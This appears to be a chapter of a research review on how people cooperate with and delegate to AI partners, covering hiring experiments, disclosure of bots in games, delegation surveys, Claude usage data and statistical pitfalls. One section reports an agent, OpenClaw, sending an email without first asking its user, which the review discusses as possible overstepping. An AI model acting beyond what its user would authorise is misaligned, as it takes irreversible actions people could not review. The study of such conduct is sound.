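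| Feature | Increase in probability of choice, in percentage points | Equivalent in points of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | 28.7 | 20 |
| AI screens, human decides | 25.7 | 18 |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 | 11 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 | 9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | 9 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons as the rate at which people would trade one feature for another. In an extreme case, if half of all applicants always chose the system with a human and the other half always chose the one with fewer errors, the averages would suggest a rate of exchange even though no applicant would accept any trade. The 19 points describe the overall popularity of systems within the tested range, so they don't show that a typical applicant would accept 19 more wrongful rejections per hundred in return for a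 human decision.

People did not favour human involvement more strongly when the AI made more mistakes. Its advantage was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The option to appeal also added about the same to a system's popularity at 10% as at 30%, even though an appeal would help more people at the higher rate. If it reversed half of all wrongful rejections, for example, it would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 at 30%. These results are not what we would expect if people wanted a human involved in order to catch the AI's mistakes, since safeguards should then matter more when mistakes are common.

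One explanation Wang and colleagues consider is that respondents value an appeal as a sign of respect. Respondents may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or they may prefer any system with an extra safeguard without working out what it would achieve. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The choices also had no consequences, respondents couldn't reject both systems, and the safeguards had no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

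The human who decides in this experiment works for the employer, so applicants who prefer a human decision-maker gain no control themselves. The two features that applicants can use themselves, the appeal and the human evaluation on request, were worth 11 and 9 points of error respectively. People who are subject to a decision may care a good deal about who makes it, even when they can't make it themselves.

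## Hidden and disclosed AI partners

The job seekers who favoured a human decision-maker knew which hiring systems had one. They may have expected a human to treat them better, or they may have disliked the idea of an AI judging them, even if it judged them well. The same ambiguity arises whenever people choose between an AI teammate and a person, or choose to play alone, as many did in Coins. It matters less when people compare two agents they know are AI, as in the target-catching game, because both have the same label.

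### Actual partner and stated partner

Researchers can separate the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of its label by independently varying who the partner is and who they say it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did this in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), where 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The bot partners ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

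| Number of participants | Believed the partner was human | Believed the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was a bot | 160 | 188 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the partner's behaviour, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the label. People cooperated slightly more with actual bots (46% of the time) than with actual humans (41%), but less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage over a human partner. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

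The effect of the label is easiest to isolate in the first few rounds. The effect was not significant in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same number of cooperative moves. After that, the partner's behaviour also depends on the label, because S++ lowers its expected payoff when people defect and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. A bot that was disclosed as one may therefore have treated people worse than an identical bot that passed as human, and some of the later gap may be a response to this treatment.

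Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, prevented such feedback by preparing the partner's replies in advance. In two experiments, 492 students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a supposedly live partner. The replies came either from student volunteers or from the language model PaLM 2, writing as invented students. On the more personal questions, people felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only if they thought it was human. Those who thought they had an AI partner felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers. The label also changes what a reply means, since a painful memory is less moving if the reader knows that nobody had it, so these differences need not reflect prejudice.

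### Human players with an AI label

A newer experiment tested the effect of the label alone by making every player human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own label, so it could not directly change how they played.

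In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 the others earned. Opponents offered AI-labelled players about 0.7 points less in the first proposal of a round. AI-labelled players also took part in slightly fewer agreements (83.5% against 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from receiving smaller shares within agreements.

One explanation for the gap is that people prefer money to go to a person who can spend it. To test this, the researchers told some groups that the AI players were independent agents and others that the AI players were deciding for a person. The gap was almost the same, £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates, although the experiment could not rule out a small difference. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player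 games when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that the participants behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was deciding.

Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gap narrowed over ten rounds with the same partners. In that time, people could have noticed that the supposed AI bargained like a person. But someone whose low offer is accepted learns that low offers work, and has no reason to make a better one.

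Telling people that a teammate is an AI does not always change how much they cooperate. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a bot in a group and let each member contribute up to 100 tokens a round to a common fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.5 and shared it equally. The 236 participants contributed about the same whether they thought the fourth member was a human or an AI, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. They point out that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. Players also could not give the AI less without giving the two other people less.

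### Choosing between humans and bots

These experiments assigned people their partners, but *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) let people choose repeatedly between a human and a bot, for money. In three experiments with 975 people, each "selector" started every round with 10 points and met two "candidates". The selector could keep the points or invest them all in one candidate. The program tripled an investment to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how much to return.

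| Selector's decision | Selector earns | Chosen candidate earns | Other candidate earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the points | 10 | – | 0 |
| Invests, candidate returns 11 | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Invests, candidate returns 19 | 19 | 11 | 0 |

Before choosing between the two candidates, the selector sent both the same question, such as how many points they would return, and read their replies. Each candidate decided how much to return without knowing whether the selector had chosen them. The selector then estimated what each would return, and saw both amounts at the end of the round. Participants' bonuses depended on their points in three randomly chosen rounds, so the choices are revealed preferences.

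A mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots. The bots ran on GPT-4o, which received the rules and a persona but no advice on strategy. The program reshuffled the players every round, so selectors could learn what humans or bots tended to do but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

In Study 1, selectors did not know that any candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots also kept their promises more reliably and wrote messages more than twice as long. A selector who always picked the longer message would have found the most profitable candidate about 76% of the time. Yet selectors chose humans and bots about equally often.

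Everyone in Study 2 was warned that some candidates might be bots. Half of the groups also saw icons identifying the bots. Study 3 repeated this with 18 rounds instead of 10. The percentages in each row of the table add up to less than 100 because selectors sometimes kept their points.

| | Chose a human | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, hidden, all rounds | 45% | 41% |
| Study 2, disclosed, first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
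| Study 2, disclosed, second half | 39% | 54% |
| Study 3, hidden, second half | 41% | 50% |

Disclosure made selectors choose bots less often at first but more often later. Low expectations do not seem to explain the early avoidance, since in the first two rounds selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans. They may have wanted a person to get the points that were not returned. If so, the roughly seven extra points that bots returned eventually outweighed that wish. Study 2 had only 15 groups per condition, and both differences were barely significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), but Study 3 found the same reversal in new groups.

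In Study 3, selectors also came to choose bots more often than humans when identities were hidden. A better partner can therefore be chosen more often without disclosure, at least over 18 rounds. But in the hidden groups, the selectors who stopped choosing humans mostly switched to keeping their points, whereas in the disclosed groups they switched to bots.

### How selectors learned

Jiang and colleagues explain the difference with a learning model. A selector holds two beliefs, $B^h$ about what humans return and $B^b$ about what bots return. If the selector chooses a human in round $t$ and gets back $R_t$ points, the beliefs change as follows:

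$$B^h_{t+1}=B^h_t+\alpha^{hh}\left(R_t-B^h_t\right)$$

$$B^b_{t+1}=B^b_t+\alpha^{hb}\left(R_t-B^h_t\right)$$

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the actual return minus the expected return. The selector applies a share $\alpha^{hh}$ of the surprise to humans and a share $\alpha^{hb}$ to bots. Two matching equations apply when the selector chooses a bot.

Suppose a selector expects every partner to return 13 points, and alternates between bots that return 19 and humans who return 11. If each partner's type is disclosed, the selector moves the expectation for that type 30% of the way toward the actual return and leaves the other expectation unchanged. If types are hidden, the selector can't tell bots from humans and moves both expectations 30% of the way.

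| After round | Chosen candidate | Return | Disclosed: belief about bots | Disclosed: belief about humans | Hidden: belief about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot | 19 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| 2 | Human | 11 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| 3 | Bot | 19 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| 4 | Human | 11 | 16.1 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

After four rounds, the selector who knows the partners' identities expects 4.1 points more from a bot than from a human. The selector who doesn't know them has had the same experiences but has no reason to prefer either type, and now overestimates humans and underestimates bots.

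The real selectors' beliefs changed in the same way. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier paper on the first two studies, reports the figures. In the hidden groups of Study 1, selectors' beliefs about humans were roughly accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans and would have received 9.7. In the disclosed groups of Study 2, they ended up expecting 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Disclosure also improved selectors' choices, which fell 2.7 points a round short of the best available option, compared with 3.9 without disclosure.

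The model with two beliefs predicted selectors' estimates better than the model with a single belief, but only when identities were disclosed, which supports the explanation. Both models assume that people learn only from the candidate they chose, but selectors also saw what the other candidate would have returned, so someone who avoided bots in the first two rounds could still find out how generous the bots were. Outside the laboratory, a person who hires a human translator rarely learns how well an AI would have done the job, so an early bias against AI may last much longer. Researchers could test this by hiding the rejected candidate's return from half the selectors.

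### Does talking sustain cooperation with an AI?

Jiang and colleagues' candidates sent one message before each choice, and the bots' choices mostly matched their messages. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested how much such talk matters when the same two players meet repeatedly. They had 234 people each play seven prisoner's dilemma games, mostly with the language model GPT-5.2. Both players earned 30 points a round if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants always knew whether their partner was a person or an AI.

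| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

People clearly cooperated more with the AI when they could talk to it, and one conversation per game was enough. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, in which people played each other, chat before the game raised cooperation from 26% to 79%, and chat before every round raised it to 90%. Those figures are not directly comparable with the ones for the AI, because the earlier game randomly reversed some moves, which makes cooperation harder. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't have pairs of people play without chat, so their experiment can't show whether talking helps as much with an AI as with a person.

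They suggest that further chat added little because there was little broken cooperation to repair. The AI opened by cooperating in about 90% of games or more, and when cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first.

People cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human when they could chat before every round (p = 0.051), and the difference shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos report no evidence of a penalty for machines once people can talk to them. But the AI differed from human partners in its behaviour as well as its label. It made a commitment in 99% of its chats, compared with 45% for people talking to people. Even participants who ignored the label would have had more reason to trust the AI, because it promised to cooperate more often. The human pairs also played at a different university from the people who chatted with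 the AI, which might account for part of the difference.

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. These figures combine humans and the AI, and the AI made about 97% of the threats, so the threat figure mostly describes the AI. They also estimate that 40% of participants cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Unconditional cooperators also can't be distinguished from people who would punish a defection until one occurs, and fewer than one in six rounds with the chatting AI followed a defection.

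### One choice or many

In Jiang and colleagues' Study 2, choices in the first two rounds suggested that people prefer human partners, but choices in the second half suggested that they prefer AI partners. Both results are revealed preferences, with the same stakes and the same options. The first choices depend on the attitudes people bring to the study, and the later ones also depend on what they have learned about the partners. An experimenter who asks for only one choice should therefore say whether the study needs to capture initial or experienced preferences. First choices matter most for a product that people try once and can easily drop, while later ones are a better guide to how people will feel about a teammate they work with every week.

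Anwar and Georgalos's participants also changed their behaviour. With the silent AI, mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Each game began with a fresh copy of the AI, so people seem to have learned what to expect from the AI in general, much as Jiang and colleagues' selectors learned about bots.

However, repetition alone does not remove a bias. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people still cooperated less with supposed bots late in the game. They had only one partner and could not see how a human would have treated them, whereas selectors in Jiang and colleagues' game could compare humans and bots directly. The bots in Jiang and colleagues' game were also much more generous than the humans. If they had been stingier, disclosure would presumably have helped selectors learn to avoid them. Jiang and colleagues tested other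 language models with the same instructions, and all but one also returned more than people did, but a company could instruct its agent to keep as much as possible.

### Deceiving participants about their partner

Researchers have to lie to some participants to fill all four cells of the two-by-two design. Godazgar and colleagues lied to everyone who saw an AI label. A university ethics board approved the study, and the researchers did not mislead anyone about how the payment worked. They told participants the truth afterwards, but by then people had already acted on the false belief. That matters more in a study like Kleinert and colleagues', where people answered personal questions for a partner who did not exist, than in a game with 12 points at stake.

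Deception also weakens the experiments, because participants have less reason to believe any label when researchers often lie about partners. About 9% of Godazgar and colleagues' participants doubted that the AI players were AI, and about 19% of those in the common-fund experiment doubted the description of their group. Even without a false label, 55% of the people in Jiang and colleagues' all-human groups thought that at least one player was a bot.

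Jiang and colleagues' Study 2 used no false labels. All participants knew that some candidates might be bots, and the groups differed only in whether icons showed which candidates were bots. The bots followed the same instructions in both conditions, so comparing the groups measures the effect of disclosure. The design can't show how people would treat a human they mistook for a bot, but that isn't needed to decide whether an AI agent should identify itself.

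Outside the laboratory, whether to disclose an AI partner is partly a legal question, since the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people might accept hidden bots in some settings if cooperation improved enough, but that a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. Study participants could likewise agree in advance that their partner's identity may be misstated in some rounds, although the warning would give them a reason to doubt every label.

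## Which tasks people say they would hand over, and what they do

In the experiments so far, researchers set the task and varied the partner. A survey can cover hundreds of tasks and show which ones people would give to an AI at all. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from 104 occupations.

### How much of their work people want to automate

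The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and all are computer work. Between January and May 2025, workers rated tasks from their own occupation that they had done themselves. For each task, they said how much they enjoyed it and how much they would worry about their job if an AI could do it. They then rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely") how much they would want an AI to do the task, assuming the AI could do all of it.

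The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Many of the tasks people most wanted to automate were record-keeping and scheduling. Payroll clerks' average was 4.60 for recording pay corrections, while editors' was 1.60 for writing articles and newsletters. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, but the correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

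The ranking of individual tasks is unreliable. Each task received no more than about eight ratings on average, and people who did the same task disagreed widely. Shao, Zope and colleagues estimated a variance of only 0.066 between tasks, against 1.254 between ratings of the same task. With eight ratings each, the share of the variation in task averages that comes from the tasks themselves is

$$\frac{0.066}{0.066+1.254/8}\approx 0.30$$

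The other 70% depends on who happened to rate each task. The researchers also analysed 238 tasks that they picked because the raters agreed with one another and the average ratings lay far from the overall mean. Among these, the task explained 40% of the variance in single ratings instead of 5%, but picking tasks this way raises the figure even if the ratings are random. Patterns across whole sectors are more reliable because they combine many ratings. In arts, design and media, for example, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

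### The Human Agency Scale

The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement in a task:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | The AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI requires human input to complete the task |
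| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Workers chose a level by saying how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Shao, Zope and colleagues call this the worker's desired level, but people may not want what they think is necessary. A payroll clerk who expects an AI to make mistakes with overtime may answer H5 but wish the answer were H1. An editor may believe an AI could write the whole newsletter but still want to write it herself.

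Equal partnership (H3) was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers also had 52 AI specialists rate the same tasks by what AI could do at the time, with at least two specialists per task. Workers and specialists chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, not much more than the 20% we would expect if both had picked at random. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than specialists for 47.5% of tasks and a lower level for the remaining 25.6%.

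Shao, Zope and colleagues conclude that workers generally want more human agency than the technology requires. But workers and specialists were both judging what a task needs, so they may have disagreed about the facts rather than about what they want. A specialist who has never had to calm an angry client may overestimate the AI, and a worker who has only seen an old chatbot may underestimate it. The specialists also did not agree closely with one another (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings are out of date because agents have improved greatly since early 2025. Workers' answers to the question about automation are better evidence of what they want, because they answered it assuming the AI could do the job.

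### Everyday tasks

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler and colleagues asked similar questions beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen scenario per area. Participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), and said what they would pay for the service.

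| Area | Example of a scenario | Average amount wanted (0–4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 | $15 |
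| Physical health | Planning workouts | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 | $5 |

The extremes were mental health, where people wanted no AI at all in 31.8% of answers, and communication, where they would give the AI the entire task in 25.3%. The averages in between are close together and depend on which scenarios the researchers included. For instance, the five work scenarios were expense claims, job applications, reviewing applicants, monitoring computer logs and writing messages about pay or performance. Many respondents do none of these in their own job, so the low figure for work doesn't show how much of their own work they would hand over.

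The two columns of figures also rank the areas differently. People wanted AI to do the most in travel but would pay as little for it as for help with mental health, perhaps because they can already book a trip without paying for help. They would pay most for help with work. People can therefore want an AI to do a task without valuing the service highly. The payments were hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000.

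### Who wants more automation?

Wheeler and colleagues looked for answers associated with wanting more automation. The table shows the change in the amount of automation wanted for each extra point on a five-point rating. It also shows the odds ratio for giving a higher answer, from a simpler model. Prior use is a yes-or-no question.

| Answer | Change in amount wanted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
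| Trusts the AI to complete the task | +0.47 | 3.03 |
| Would want the AI to lead in a human-AI team | +0.20 | 1.64 |
| Has used AI for this task before | +0.16 | 1.42 |
| Expects to save money | +0.07 | 1.36 |
| Worries that life would be less fulfilling | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Is concerned about privacy | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.95 (n.s.) |
| Thinks collaboration would be needed | +0.01 (n.s.) | 1.00 (n.s.) |

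Trust has by far the largest effect. Moving from no trust to complete trust goes with wanting almost two steps more automation (4 × 0.47), while moving from no worry about fulfilment to extreme worry goes with wanting a third of a step less. But people's answers about trust and automation may have influenced each other, as with the warmth ratings in Coins. The model also combines differences between people with differences between tasks, so we can't tell whether a given person wants more automation on the tasks where they trust the AI more, or whether trusting people want more of it on every task.

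People may still take privacy into account, despite the result for it. Someone who fears that an agent will leak their bank details may trust it less, and holding trust constant in the model removes any effect that privacy has through trust. The result for collaboration has the same problem as the Human Agency Scale, because respondents rated how much collaboration would be needed, not how much they wanted.

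Everyone who wanted at least a little automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described assistance or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI doing the task itself, and 25.6% described both. So 40.6% described only assistance or collaboration, and 22.4% described only the AI doing the task itself. The answers varied by task. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, people wanted the AI to do it, while in 91.9% of answers about emotional distress, they wanted support or collaboration.

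Wheeler and colleagues interpret these answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find free times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI does. Others may have wanted the final say but not mentioned it, since nobody asked them directly. An answer can also count as both assistance and execution without mentioning approval, for example if the respondent asks the AI to explain some options and then draft a budget.

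### What people do with a chatbot

Shao, Zope and colleagues compared workers' wishes for automation with usage records from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers call this a mismatch, but if all 923 occupations with tasks listed in O*NET used Claude equally, any ten would account for about 1.1%. The figure shows that these occupations aren't heavy users, but not that they use AI unusually little.

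*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the Human Agency Scale to behaviour in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with a language model and gave the Stanford University researchers only grouped results.

The model classified 72% of the conversations it could assess as H4, which the study labels "human leads, AI assists". H1 and H2 together made up 18.2%, leaving about 10% for H3 and H5. Workers most often chose H3, so these figures, taken at face value, mean that people keep more control in practice than workers said they would need.

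The share at H1 or H2 varied greatly by task. It was 58.7% for making presentations, 53.3% for converting documents between formats and only 4.9% for personal medical guidance. This fits the surveys, where people preferred to hand over routine production but get assistance with personal matters. The levels the language model assigned also varied widely within almost every kind of task, so the task alone doesn't determine how much people hand over.

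The 72% depends heavily on how the researchers defined H4. The language model had to choose H4 if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That covers almost any conversation in which the user answers a question or adds a detail, even if the user isn't leading. For example, someone who asks about a rash, answers three questions and follows the advice has supplied essential input, even though the AI has done most of the thinking.

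On other measures in the same study, users directed the AI much less closely. They tended to give vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the entire output at once. Shao, Zhao and colleagues call this "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management". But at every level of importance, the most common response was to adapt the output substantially, and the share of users who left it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious ones. People may therefore hand over the first draft of a task and take control afterwards, which a single level for the whole conversation can't show.

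### When the agent sends the email

An agent may act on a bad answer that a chatbot's user could ignore. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The files were invented, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales.

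| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues argue that people regret delegating because the agent oversteps its permission rather than because it makes errors. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most found its content adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, even if it did the job well.

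Students also rated the email as the task the agent had done least well, so lower quality could explain part of the drop in trust. Or they may have marked the email down because they had not seen it before it went out. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every student the same good email and show it to only half of them before the agent sends it.

Whether the agent overstepped its permission is also debatable, since sending the email was part of the task. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still thought it should have waited for a review. The students had authorised an email without knowing what it would say, so their complaint is better evidence that people want to see a message before it goes out than that they want to approve every action.

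Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object more to actions that are irreversible and visible to others than to high stakes. They compare the email with the submission check, which had higher stakes but prompted little demand for approval. But in the submission check, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted anyone, so the demand for approval could come from contacting someone, from not being able to undo it, or from both. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Students also did the tasks in the same order, and after each one they had to name its most confusing or risky aspect, which invited complaints.

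None of the students ruled out using the agent again, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. But the tasks were assigned, so the study doesn't show what students would choose to delegate. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do choose what to delegate. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. This suggests that people may ask for less approval once they know an agent, though those who disliked it may have stopped using it before they became experienced. The pattern also may not hold for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, because programmers can usually undo a change to their code.

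### Why surveys and records of use may disagree

Part of the gap arises because the surveys and actual use involve different agents. Respondents in both surveys said how much they would hand over if an AI could do the entire task, but users decide whether to rely on a particular product that makes mistakes. Users may also misjudge the product, as Ellis and Huang's participants did with two agents, when only 56% delegated to the better one. People can therefore hand over less than they said they would without changing their mind about what they want.

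People also choose which tasks to bring to an AI. Suppose a clerk has 100 tasks and wants an AI to do 40 of them alone and help with the other 60. The chatbot has no access to the payroll system, so she brings it only 10 of the 40, along with 50 of the 60. A researcher reading her conversations would see her delegate 10 tasks out of 60, or 17%, although she wants to delegate 40%. Any tasks she wanted to keep entirely for herself would also be missing from the conversations, which would bias the figure upward.

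The choice of product matters for the same reason. Shao, Zhao and colleagues left out Claude Code and Cowork, which Anthropic built for handing over longer jobs. In an earlier report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Businesses use that interface to build Claude into their own software, so often no person takes part in the conversation.

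The measured share of automation also depends on how conversations are classified. By Anthropic's categories, about half of Claude.ai use was automation, but by the Human Agency Scale only 18.2% of conversations were at H1 or H2. The data come from different periods, but the definitions probably also contribute to a difference this large. A request to write a cover letter could count as automation because the AI writes it, or as human-led because the user has to supply their work history.

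The language model may also misapply the definitions. For each measure, Shao, Zhao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from a public collection. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote its instructions until every label matched on the same conversations. A model that is right three-quarters of the time would label ten new conversations all correctly about 6% of the time, and a perfect score is more likely on conversations used to revise the instructions. The researchers then ran the measures on 10,000 more conversations, but only to check that the labels varied, not that they were correct.

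People's descriptions of their own use can differ from the records too. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about working with AI. According to The Decoder, 65% described the AI's role as augmentation, meaning they worked with it, and 35% as automation, while Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations had found a nearly even split. The professionals may have exaggerated their own part in the work. They may also have counted the editing they did after closing the chat, which the records don't include.

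### What a fair comparison would need

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by adding a survey of Claude users to the records of use. About 9,700 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Because both sources cover Claude users, the people surveyed differ less from the people observed, but the comparison leaves out people who chose not to use Claude and tasks that users never brought to it.

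A fair comparison of stated and actual delegation would use the same people, tasks and agent for both. Researchers could recruit payroll clerks, list all the computer tasks they do in a month, and let them try an agent with access to their payroll software. For a random selection of these tasks, each clerk would say how much they want the agent to do and, separately, how much help they expect the agent to need. The clerks would then have to do these tasks, unlike participants in the conjoint experiments on hiring systems.

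Over the following month, the software would offer to hand each selected task to the AI whenever it came up, and the clerk could refuse. The researchers would record which tasks the clerk handed over, whether the clerk asked to approve the result and how much of it the clerk redid. They would have to count refusals too, or they would again study only the tasks people bring to AI. If they used a language model to label the records, they would need to check its labels against several hundred cases that people had labelled and that had not been used to write the model's instructions.

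The clerks could then answer the same questions again. Suppose one had said she would hand over all pay corrections but handed over only half. If she now says she wants to check the difficult ones herself, experience has changed her preference. If she still wants to hand over all of them but found the agent too slow, her preference is the same and the agent's slowness kept her from acting on it.

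## What can distort the results, and how the designs compare

A month-long study of payroll clerks would show what they hand over to one agent, but they might treat another quite differently. Most experiments on AI teammates test only a few agents.

### Hundreds of ratings, eight agents

Siu and colleagues collected 482 ratings, two from each of 241 Hanabi players, but the ratings cover only eight agents. Each agent has a single value for a trait such as how varied its moves are, so the sample size for a claim about traits is eight. Ratings from sixty people reveal a lot about the agent they rated, but not how other agents with equally varied moves would fare.

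This changes how large a correlation must be to reach p = 0.05. The threshold is 0.09 with 482 independent cases, 0.71 with eight agent averages, and 0.75 with the seven averages that remain without RandomBot.

Siu and colleagues compared individual ratings with each agent's average on a trait, and their p-values are consistent with a sample of about 480 independent ratings, or about 400 without RandomBot. They used a stricter significance threshold to guard against chance findings from running 18 tests, but that doesn't correct for having only eight agents.

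Their correlations are not directly comparable with 0.71, because people disagree about the same agent, which weakens any correlation with individual ratings. If agents are weighted by their number of ratings, the two kinds of correlation are related by

$$r_{\text{ratings}} = \eta \times r_{\text{averages}}$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents. The paper doesn't give $\eta$, but it can't be smaller than the strongest correlation between ratings and any measure that has one value per agent. Without RandomBot, that is the 0.33 for instantaneous coordination. So the correlations with agent averages are at most about three times the published ones. For the self-play score, the limit is 0.17 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.5, and for discards of playable cards it is about 0.6. Both fall short of 0.75. Of the straight-line relations that cover all seven agents,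 only the one for varied moves could pass, at up to 0.9.

The results also depend heavily on which agents are included. Leaving out RandomBot removed the puzzling positive correlation between ratings and how often agents played cards known to be unplayable. When Siu and colleagues also left out HolmesBot, the correlation became negative, at about −0.16.

An experiment that uses only a few agents also may not test what it claims to test. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, by Wells and Windschitl, makes this point about social psychology in general. The 2021 Hanabi study used SmartBot to represent all rule-based agents and Other-Play to represent all learned ones, so any quirk of either agent would look like an effect of its type.

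*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) offers a remedy, a model that allows for differences between stimuli as well as between participants. Applied to agents, it could be

$$\text{rating}_{pa} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_a + u_p + v_a + e_{pa}$$

Here $x_a$ is the trait of agent $a$, $u_p$ is how generously person $p$ rates, $v_a$ covers everything else about the agent that affects its ratings, and $e_{pa}$ is what remains. Everyone who meets an agent shares its $v_a$, so recruiting more people doesn't average it out. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false positive rate of a model without $v_a$ rises with the number of participants, up to 100%.

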